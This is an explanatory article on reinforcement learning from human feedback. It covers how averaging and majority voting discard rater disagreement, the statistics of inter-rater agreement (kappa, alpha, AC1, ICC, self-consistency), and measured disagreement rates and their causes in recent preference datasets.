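# Reporting Rater Disagreement Alongside Averaged Human Feedback in AI Training

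## How do human ratings become a training score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to write by predicting text. Developers pay or ask people, called raters, to compare or score the model's responses. Raters often disagree, but the training procedure needs a single number for each response, so the developer combines their judgements. The developer usually passes on the combined figure without the spread, meaning how the individual judgements of one item were divided (3 votes to 2, say, or 5 to 0). Whether developers should record and publish that spread depends partly on what ordinary training does to it.

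Developers train AI on human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of this method to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from people's comparisons.

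### The steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents the same training sequence as standard.

The developer starts with a model that has already trained on answers written by people, then samples several responses to each prompt in a new set. At OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts yielded a large number of judgments that one response was better than another.

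The developer fits a reward model to these statements. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of text. Fitting means adjusting the model until it gives higher numbers to the responses that raters preferred than to the ones they rejected.

In the final step, which involves no raters, the language model writes responses to further prompts (31,000 of them at OpenAI, none with a human label). The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the language model can exploit flaws in the score. Using a separate reward model lets a developer test it by itself and train on many more prompts than anyone rated. However, the raters' judgements affect this step only through the score, so any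 information the developer dropped when combining them cannot be recovered here.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the comparisons. This method relies on the same formula for preference, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it has the same problem of deciding whose preferences count. Automatic checks have not replaced raters everywhere, since a program can verify a sum but not that a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge outputs.

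Raters can give ratings (4 out of 5 for a single response) or comparisons (B is better than A). Comparisons often record how much better one response is. Anthropic's early interface for Claude offered eight points, from "A much better" to "B much better". But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". This puts "much better" and "slightly better" under one label before anyone combines different raters' judgements.

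### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores the reward model gives them. P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the gap between them is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefers A, the matching gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

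The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Liu and colleagues explain that adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can never show whether a response is good in absolute terms. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

The standard derivation of the formula also assumes that each response has one true score, the same for every rater, and that a rater's choice reflects that score plus random noise. Under this assumption, raters disagree only by chance, so the formula cannot represent a rater whose preferences consistently differ from those of other raters.

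### What averaging removes

Suppose six raters score two responses from 1 to 5. All six give the first response a 3, while three give the second a 1 and three give it a 5. Both responses have a mean score of 3, though no rater gave the second a 3. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0 for the first response and 2 for the second. A reward model trained on the means gets the same target for both responses, even though the raters agreed that the first was passable and were sharply divided on the second.

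Votes behave in a similar way. Let ten raters compare A with B and split 6–4, and let ten raters split 9–1 on another pair. Majority vote labels both pairs "A wins". Had the developer kept every vote, the two pairs would have pulled the scores to different places. With a 6–4 split, the quantity that fitting tries to make small is

−[ 0.6 · ln σ(z) + 0.4 · ln(1 − σ(z)) ]

where z is the score gap. It is smallest when σ(z) = 0.6, that is, at a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. For the 9–1 split the same calculation gives ln 9 = 2.20. Under the majority label the second term disappears, and the quantity keeps shrinking however large the gap becomes. Nothing in the label itself holds the gap at 0.41 or at 2.20; only the other items and the length of training do. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two treatments directly, and their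 reward models produced smaller gaps when they trained on the share of raters preferring A than when they trained on majority labels.

Keeping every vote gives a better record of how the raters voted than keeping only the winner, but a 6–4 split is still ambiguous. All ten raters might lean slightly towards A, each picking it six times in ten, or six might firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a way to represent the second case, in which each type of person has their own Bradley-Terry score function. If the score gap between A and B is +5 for the six and −5 for the four, the expected share for A is about 60%, the same as for ten raters who all have a gap of 0.41. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases, since raters with a slight preference would repeat their own choice only about 52% of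 the time and those with a firm preference about 99%. Hiring a hundred raters would not, since the split would be near 60–40 either way.

Raters can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 vote could mean one person misread the post. With so few votes and no information about the raters, a mistake can't be distinguished from a real difference of opinion.

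Some reward models output a variance alongside the score, but Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine both. Under the bell-curve version of the formula that they analyse, a mean gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4 predicts a 60% share for A, and so does a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1.

When raters differ, fitting one score to all of them amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the formula in this setting as a social-choice assumption, an implicit decision about how to weigh people against each other. Suppose six raters favour A with a gap of +2 and four favour B with a gap of −5. The mean of the ten individual gaps is −0.8, which puts B ahead. The expected vote is 53% for A, and the pooled fit returns a gap of +0.12, which puts A ahead. Neither result is plainly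 right, since a gap reflects how consistently a person chooses, which is at best a rough guide to how much they care. Choosing between the two results means deciding how much weight each rater's preferences get, but the fitted score doesn't show that a choice was made.

### Three ways the spread is lost

To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, so although it had about 40 contractors, it could not see whether they disagreed on those comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that several labels per comparison could have shown where contractors disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target in those places, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group. A reward model can recover a little of this disagreement from single labels, because conflicting labels on similar prompts push the fitted gap between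 the two responses' scores towards zero, but this is an inference across comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, so standard RLHF has to infer strength entirely by generalising across comparisons.

Majority vote loses the spread differently, because the developer pays for several judgements and then discards the losing ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when a prompt has many acceptable answers, this step determines which interpretations reach the trained model at all. The result can also depend on how ties are broken. MultiPref, a public dataset, has judgements from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on each of 10,461 comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. A split between two people has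 no majority, so a tie-breaking rule has to supply the label. Depending on the rule, the share of items where the expert and crowd labels had opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, with no change in the votes.

Many pipelines average ratings instead of taking a majority vote, but filtering the ratings can have much the same effect as a vote. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, three to five raters compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to +3. The developers, Wang and colleagues, kept the three judgements closest to each other and dropped the item if those three differed by more than 2. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result to a whole number. Five raters who give 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2 therefore produce the same result as three who all give 2. Wang and colleagues used the filter because they thought a wide split suggested that the task was too subjective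 or that raters had missed something. They also excluded items that averaged out to 0 from reward-model training, including pairs on which some raters slightly preferred one response and some the other. Together, the two exclusions keep many contested items away from the reward model.

Pooling every vote keeps the most information, but it still loses some, and the loss is harder to notice. The gap between the two responses' scores reflects both the share of votes for A and how strongly people prefer A, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The table shows the results of all three procedures for three pairs of responses, each with ten raters available.

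| What the ten raters think | One rater per item | Majority vote | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4, everyone leaning slightly to A | one vote, 60% likely to be A | A | gap of 0.41 |
| 6–4, six firmly for A and four firmly for B | one vote, 60% likely to be A | A | gap of 0.41 |
| 9–1 | one vote, 90% likely to be A | A | gap of 2.20 |

A developer can't distinguish the first two rows using any of the columns. To distinguish them, the developer needs to know which rater cast each vote, either across many items or on repeated items.

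### Recording, using and publishing

A developer can record the spread in ratings, use it, or publish it, and the three are easily confused. Recording it means having more than one rater judge at least some items and storing each judgement with a code for the rater. Using it means letting it affect training, whether by fitting to vote shares or by building a reward model that outputs a range as well as a score. Publishing it means giving outsiders the individual votes or a summary of them.

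A developer can do one of these without the others. Several people rated each response in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, but Jha reports that its ratings release contains averaged scores with no rater identities. Fang and colleagues were able to compute vote shares for each item from the dataset's later preference release. A laboratory could also train on vote shares and publish nothing. According to Lambert, contracts with the vendors who supply raters often restrict what a laboratory may release.

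The earlier decisions are also harder to reverse. A developer who stored the votes but ignored them can still use them to train the next reward model, or release them later. If only one person judged each item, the developer would have to hire raters again to find out how much others would have disagreed.

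## How is agreement between raters measured?

A developer who keeps every judgement can summarise disagreement for each item or across the whole dataset. Papers often give a single figure for the dataset. The same votes can produce a figure close to 0 or close to 1 depending on the formula, so a reader needs to know which formula the developer used and what it assumes.

### The spread on one item

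The simplest measure for one item is the vote share, the fraction of raters who chose a given answer. If there are only two answers, the vote share and the number of raters describe the spread completely. If there are more, the developer can list the share for each answer or condense the shares into their entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ · log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of raters who chose answer j, and Σ is the sum over all answers. Entropy is 0 when all raters agree and highest when their votes split evenly. With two answers, the maximum is 1 bit.

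Entropy does not measure how far apart the answers are. Suppose five raters score one response 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and another 1, 1, 1, 5, 5. Both sets of scores have an entropy of 0.97, but the standard deviation is 0.49 for the first response and 1.96 for the second. The standard deviation therefore suits numerical scores better.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, James (2026) recommends reporting this kind of dispersion next to any agreement coefficient. The figure for a single item is rough if few raters judged it. For example, five people drawn from an evenly split population will all agree about one time in 16.

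### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement between two raters is the share of items they answered the same way. With more than two raters, the term is ambiguous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the items on which all raters agree, while other authors count the pairs of raters who agree. The table shows the votes and the matching pairs for five raters who chose between A and B on four items.

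| Item | Votes (A–B) | Vote share for A | Entropy (bits) | Rater pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4–1 | 80% | 0.72 | 60% |
| 3 | 3–2 | 60% | 0.97 | 40% |
| 4 | 0–5 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

The raters were unanimous on two of the four items, so agreement is 50% by the strict count. Averaging the last column gives 75%. The 40% for item 3 is the lowest value possible, because five raters choosing between two answers always leave at least four matching pairs out of ten. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives this minimum for any odd number of raters n as (n − 1) / 2n, which is 33% for three raters and rises towards 50% as the panel grows. Pairwise agreement of 45% among five raters is therefore only five percentage points above the minimum.

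### Cohen's kappa

Raters who never read the items would still agree on some of them. Chance-corrected measures try to remove this part. The best known, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is for two raters who label the same items:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Multiplying the two raters' rates of using each label and adding up the products gives Pₑ. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

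Suppose two raters label 200 answers acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 170, or 85%. If each rater calls half the answers acceptable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each instead calls 90% acceptable, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

The drop occurs because, with skewed labels, the raters seldom agreed on which answers were unacceptable. Each rater called 20 answers unacceptable, but they agreed on only 5, compared with 85 out of 100 when the labels were balanced. Almost all of their agreement in the skewed case was on answers they both called acceptable.

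Cohen's formula keeps the two raters' label rates separate, so, oddly, a pair can get a higher kappa because they disagree about how common a label is. If two raters agree on 60% of items and each uses label A half the time, their kappa is 0.20. If another pair also agrees on 60%, but one rater uses A for 70% of items and the other for 30%, chance agreement falls from 50% to 42% and kappa rises to 0.31. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the pair's average rate for each label and gives 0.20 in both cases.

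### More raters, missing ratings and scales

Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's approach to larger panels in 1971. For each item, Fleiss's kappa takes the share of rater pairs that agree:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where n is the number of ratings per item and nᵢⱼ is the number of raters who gave item i the label j. Pₒ is the average of these shares. Pₑ is the sum of the squared overall label shares, and the last step is the same as Cohen's. In the four-item example Pₒ is 0.75. Label A received 12 of the 20 votes, so Pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.48. The raters may differ from item to item, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

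Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, does not have this restriction. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two judgements in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. Alpha uses whatever pairs of judgements exist, so it can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but an item with a single rating contributes nothing. OpenAI collected one label for most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so it could have computed alpha only for those that several raters labelled.

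With unordered labels, every mismatch counts as 1. On the four items above, alpha is 0.51 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.48. Menzner and Leidner show that the difference is a small-sample correction that disappears as the data grow. Alpha pools the raters' rates as Scott's pi does, so on a large sample it would be about 0.20 for the pair with opposite habits, while Cohen's kappa is 0.31. James is therefore mistaken in writing that alpha equals Cohen's kappa for two raters with unordered labels and no missing labels.

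Alpha also works for ordered and numerical scales, because the developer can choose how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, ratings of 4 and 5 add 1 to the disagreement, while ratings of 1 and 5 add 16. Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two raters and counts close ratings as partial agreement.

For numerical scores there is also the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters or random error. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), in which three people rated search results on a six-point scale, uses the version known as ICC(3,1):

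ICC(3,1) = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1) · MS_error)

Here k is the number of raters. MS_items is k times the variance of the items' average scores, and MS_error measures the variation left over after allowing for each item's and each rater's average.

The formula adjusts for each rater's average, so it doesn't count one rater being harsher than another as disagreement. If one rater scores four responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, ICC(3,1) is a perfect 1. ICC(2,1), which does count the difference in level, is 0.77. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* describes its version as a measure of absolute consistency, which is misleading because that version ignores differences in level. A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so a rater's harshness does no harm if the same rater scores both responses in a pair. If different people score them,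 a difference in harshness looks like a difference in quality. Versions of the ICC for the average of several raters' scores normally give higher values than the single-rater versions.

| Measure | Number of raters | Type of judgement | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two | unordered labels | no |
| Weighted kappa | two | ordered scale | no |
| Fleiss's kappa | two or more | unordered labels | no, every item needs the same number |
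| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | labels, ordered scales or numbers | yes |
| ICC | two or more | numerical scores | not with the formula above |

### When one label is much more common

The drop in kappa from 0.70 to 0.17 at the same 85% agreement is an example of the kappa paradox. Real cases can be more extreme. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants know when to apply a stored user preference. Two raters checked a sample of its material, judging whether 400 requests were natural and answerable. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so they agreed on 391, or 97.75%. Chance agreement at those rates is 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

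The same two raters also judged whether the preference applied in each of 400 situations, which Lu and colleagues had designed so that it would apply in half. The raters agreed on 99.25% of them, and kappa was 0.985. Percentage agreement on the two questions differs by 1.5 points, but kappa differs by almost 1. On a third question, both raters accepted all 400 items, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero.

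Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* (2023) describes both positions. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term uses every rating, as if raters had assigned all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that any measure will have trouble showing high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. The PairPref figures fit the second view better. The kappa near 0 reflects a lack of evidence that the raters could identify the same bad requests. This doesn't mean they were careless, since there may have been hardly any bad requests to find.

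Gwet's alternative, AC1, which his handbook on AgreeStat presents as resistant to the paradox, keeps Cohen's formula but changes the chance term:

Pₑ = Σ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) / (K − 1)

K is the number of labels and πⱼ is the average rate at which raters use label j. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the paradox, points out that this term cannot exceed 0.5. It also shrinks as the labels become more skewed, whereas Cohen's term grows. The table compares the two coefficients on the examples so far and on two imaginary raters who ignore the items and label at random, choosing "acceptable" 90% of the time.

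| Case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels split 50–50 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Labels split 90–10 | 85% | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| PairPref, natural and answerable | 97.75% | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Random labelling, 90–10 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Menzner and Leidner object that AC1 can be positive even when raters label independently of each other, as the last row illustrates. Two people who never looked at the items would score 0.78, almost as high as the 0.82 of the two who did. AC1 avoids alarmingly low values on skewed data, but a high AC1 on such data is weak evidence that the raters can tell good items from bad. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the verbal grades researchers use for kappa do not apply to AC1.

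Some researchers now report several measures together. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 because most of its items were correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one rater gave every item the same label, and the paper relies on the other two measures to conclude that reliability was strong. But if one rater never rejects anything, none of the three can show whether the raters would reject the same items.

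Reporting agreement on each label separately would help more. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. In the 90–10 example, this is 92% for "acceptable" and 25% for "unacceptable". In the PairPref case, it is 99% for acceptances and 0% for rejections. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at these figures and choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that researchers can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

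### Comparisons, ties and confidence scales

Developers can avoid the skewed-label problem in preference data by randomising the order of the two responses and barring ties. The better response then comes first about half the time, so raters without a position bias choose "first" and "second" about equally often. This makes chance agreement 50%, and kappa simplifies to 2Pₒ − 1. Raters who agree on 73% of comparisons have a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

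Kappa for comparisons depends on how the developer codes the votes. Suppose every comparison is between a new model and an old one, each rater prefers the new model 80% of the time, and two raters agree on 73% of comparisons. If the votes are coded by position, as "first" or "second", and the order is random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.46. If they are coded by model, as "new" or "old", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and kappa is 0.16. Both values are correct, but coding by position compares the raters with people who guess blindly, while coding by model compares them with people who know that the new model usually wins. A published kappa for comparisons is hard to interpret unless the developer says which coding it used.

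Ties complicate the calculation further. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons and may answer "first", "second" or "tie". On 60 comparisons both choose a response, and they choose the same one 51 times. On 30, one rater calls a tie and the other doesn't, with each rater calling the tie half the time. On the last 10, both call a tie. There are at least three reasonable ways to score this:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Kappa |
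|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third label | 61% | 0.41 |
| A tie against a choice earns half credit | 76% | 0.49 |
| Drop every comparison with a tie | 85% | 0.70 |

Dropping ties gives the highest agreement figure because it removes the comparisons where at least one rater couldn't choose between the responses. Not allowing ties keeps those comparisons in, but raters with no preference have to guess, and two guesses match only half the time.

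Confidence scales raise a similar choice between measuring agreement on the full scale and measuring it only on which response raters prefer. On an eight-point scale like Anthropic's, from "A much better" to "B much better", raters who used every point equally would match exactly only 12.5% of the time by chance. Exact agreement will also be low because two people who both prefer A may differ on whether it is "better" or "much better". A measure that gives partial credit for near matches, such as alpha for ordered data, accounts for this. But it typically counts the step from "slightly A" to "slightly B" about the same as any other, even though that is the only step that reverses the preference. Many developers reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so agreement on the preferred response alone is closer to what the reward model receives. Agreement on the full scale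 shows whether raters also share a sense of how large the differences are.

### Fixed thresholds

Researchers often judge a coefficient by whether it passes a fixed value. Krippendorff's guideline is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. Landis and Koch, whose 1977 scale for kappa is also popular, call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. For comparisons without ties, 73% agreement is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but too low to use under Krippendorff's guideline. Reaching 0.667 would take about 83% agreement, and reaching 0.80 would take 90%.

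Krippendorff was strict partly because he worked in content analysis, where readers sort texts into categories and researchers then analyse the categories instead of the texts. In that setting, how far the data fall short of perfect agreement matters much more than whether the readers did better than chance. He also treated readers as interchangeable, so any difference between them counts as error. But he didn't regard his minimums as universal, and thought they should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences.

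Many papers repeat thresholds for acceptable agreement without the reasoning behind them. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* describes alphas above 0.667 as acceptable and above 0.800 as high, and reports 0.81. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets the bar for an acceptable kappa at 0.6. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their own bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so the same 85% agreement can pass a threshold with one mix of labels and fail it with another.

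Sampling error is another difficulty. If two raters agree on 73 of 100 comparisons and their kappa is 0.46, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.63. James recommends publishing such intervals. Lu and colleagues calculated theirs by bootstrapping, or recomputing the figure on thousands of random resamples of the data. Krippendorff dealt with sampling error by estimating the probability that alpha falls below the chosen minimum.

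Passing a threshold doesn't establish validity either. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) warn that datasets above the usual thresholds can still give misleading results when developers use them to test a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. In their example, the labels are correct for 90% of items. A perfect classifier would match 90% of the labels, but a classifier that is correct for only 80% of items could match just as many if it repeated every mistake in the labels.

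A threshold can also encourage developers to remove disagreement instead of understanding it. If they calculate agreement after applying a filter like NVIDIA's, which keeps only the closest judgements of each item, the figure will be too high.

For RLHF, the most important objection is to Krippendorff's assumption that raters are interchangeable. The assumption is reasonable when raters apply a written rule, such as marking any answer that contains a false statement. But when raters say which of two poems they prefer, their disagreement may be the information the developer needs. James cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and propose comparing a study's agreement with the agreement reached when the study is repeated. Krippendorff's principle that the standard should depend on the consequences of error still applies to preference data, but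 there is little reason to think that 0.667 or 0.80 is the right threshold.

### Self-consistency

A developer cannot tell from these coefficients whether raters disagree because they hold different views or because each of them is inconsistent. To find out, the developer can measure self-consistency, which is how often a rater repeats a judgement when shown the same item again, or an equivalent one such as the same two responses in reverse order. The same formulas apply, with two occasions in place of two raters.

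Self-consistency limits agreement between raters, since people who often reverse their own choices can't reliably match anyone else's. For two-way choices there is an exact limit, provided that a rater's choices vary independently from one occasion to the next. If S₁ and S₂ are the self-consistency of two raters and P is how often they agree with each other, then

2P − 1 ≤ √[ (2S₁ − 1)(2S₂ − 1) ]

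To see why, let x be a rater's probability of choosing A on an item minus the probability of choosing B. Two raters agree on that item with probability (1 + x₁x₂) / 2, and one rater repeats a choice with probability (1 + x²) / 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of x₁x₂ across all the items can't exceed the square root of the product of the average of x₁² and the average of x₂².

If two raters each repeat 80% of their choices when shown the same comparisons again, they can agree with each other on at most 80% of them. If one repeats 90% and the other 70%, the limit is 78%. Raters who agree on 73% of comparisons and each repeat 75% of their own choices agree about as often as their own inconsistency allows. If they agree on 73% but each repeat 95%, most of their disagreement reflects lasting differences between them.

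Low self-consistency can be a sign of carelessness, but a conscientious rater with only a slight preference will also change answers often. High self-consistency can mislead too, because a rater may remember the earlier answer and repeat it. Waiting several days and mixing the repeats in with new items makes this less likely.

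## How much do raters disagree, and why?

Early RLHF papers reported that people agreed on about three comparisons in four. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among raters who had produced none of it. If the raters had only two options, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 to 0.55.

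The researchers knew the task well and still disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons, so carelessness can't fully explain rater disagreement. Prompts may be unclear, raters may differ in taste or values, and some raters may have no settled preference. The cause matters because developers would want to remove errors but might want to keep differences in values.

### Agreement in recent datasets

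Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 are often lower, partly because many recent datasets let raters call a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two graduate students judge each of 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with "none" as a third option. The students gave the same answer for 59% of the pairs and chose opposite responses for only 19%. For the remaining 22%, only one student had a preference.

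Ties matter even more in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas. They gave the same answer in only 44% of comparisons, but chose opposite ideas in just 10%. Whether they agreed more or less than the students depends on how a reader counts ties.

Whether an agreement rate counts as high also depends on how often raters would agree by chance. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three raters choose among four labels, including a tie. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%, so pairs of raters agreed 57% of the time on average. *SocialArena* calls this a high level of consistency because three raters picking labels at random would be unanimous only 6% of the time. But raters guessing between only two of the labels would be unanimous 25% of the time and would never split three ways.

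Different definitions of disagreement can also give different rates for the same dataset. Jha, who counted a tie against a choice as a disagreement, found that MultiPref's two experts disagreed on half the items. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at all four raters and called an item contested if those raters preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. Under this rule, 39% of MultiPref items were contested, as were 24% of items in HelpSteer2, whose raters scored each response separately. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref items and 15% of HelpSteer2 items.

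The share of contested items also rises with the number of raters. If each rater picks the more popular response 90% of the time, two raters will disagree on 18% of items, but a group of four will have at least one dissenter on 34%. Weighted kappa compares raters in pairs, so adding raters doesn't by itself raise or lower it. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

### What raters disagree about

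Zhang and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement. They read 100 contested items from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new items from each dataset, often giving an item more than one cause, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
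|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Saying the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
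| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Another source was underspecified tasks, such as a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One response described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. In MultiPref, raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better about four times as often as they disagreed about whether to refuse.

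Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and much less from errors. The table supports this only in part. The three researchers agreed moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, and they labelled only contested items. Responses often differ in length, so without comparing items on which raters agreed, we can't tell how often length caused the disagreement. Even if it did, a rater who prefers the shorter answer today may choose the longer one next week, so attributing the disagreement to lasting personal taste would require evidence that raters repeat their choices.

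### The item, the question and the rater

If some items are inherently contentious, raters should disagree about them however a developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same students judge the same responses in two ways. The students rated each response from 1 to 5, and they also compared responses in pairs, saying which was better and whether it was a little or much better. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order.

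Agreement was similar in both formats. Kappa for which response was better was 0.40 when students compared responses directly and 0.38 when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the preference from the students' ratings. This counts against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. But the students disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, which happened on about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between these two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two unrelated sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.11.

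They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on how the developer sets the task than on the items themselves. However, no student repeated an item in the same format, so some of the mismatch could be inconsistency that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, so students could interpret it differently each time.

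The study casts some doubt on personal taste as the main cause. A student's preferences in the two formats matched with a kappa of 0.50, only slightly above the 0.40 for two different students in the comparison format. If lasting differences in taste caused most of the disagreement, students should have matched themselves much more closely than they matched each other. The change of format may have made students look less consistent than they are, so asking them twice in the same format would be a fairer test.

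Developers also decide whom to hire, and that choice can change the labels. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

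This shows that two raters who agree may not share everyone's preference, but it doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose all four raters come from one population in which each person picks the more popular response 80% of the time. When the two raters in each pair agree, the pairs will still pick opposite responses about 11% of the time. To show a difference between experts and crowdworkers, Jha would need to compare the 9.2% with the rate for two pairs of crowdworkers or two pairs of experts.

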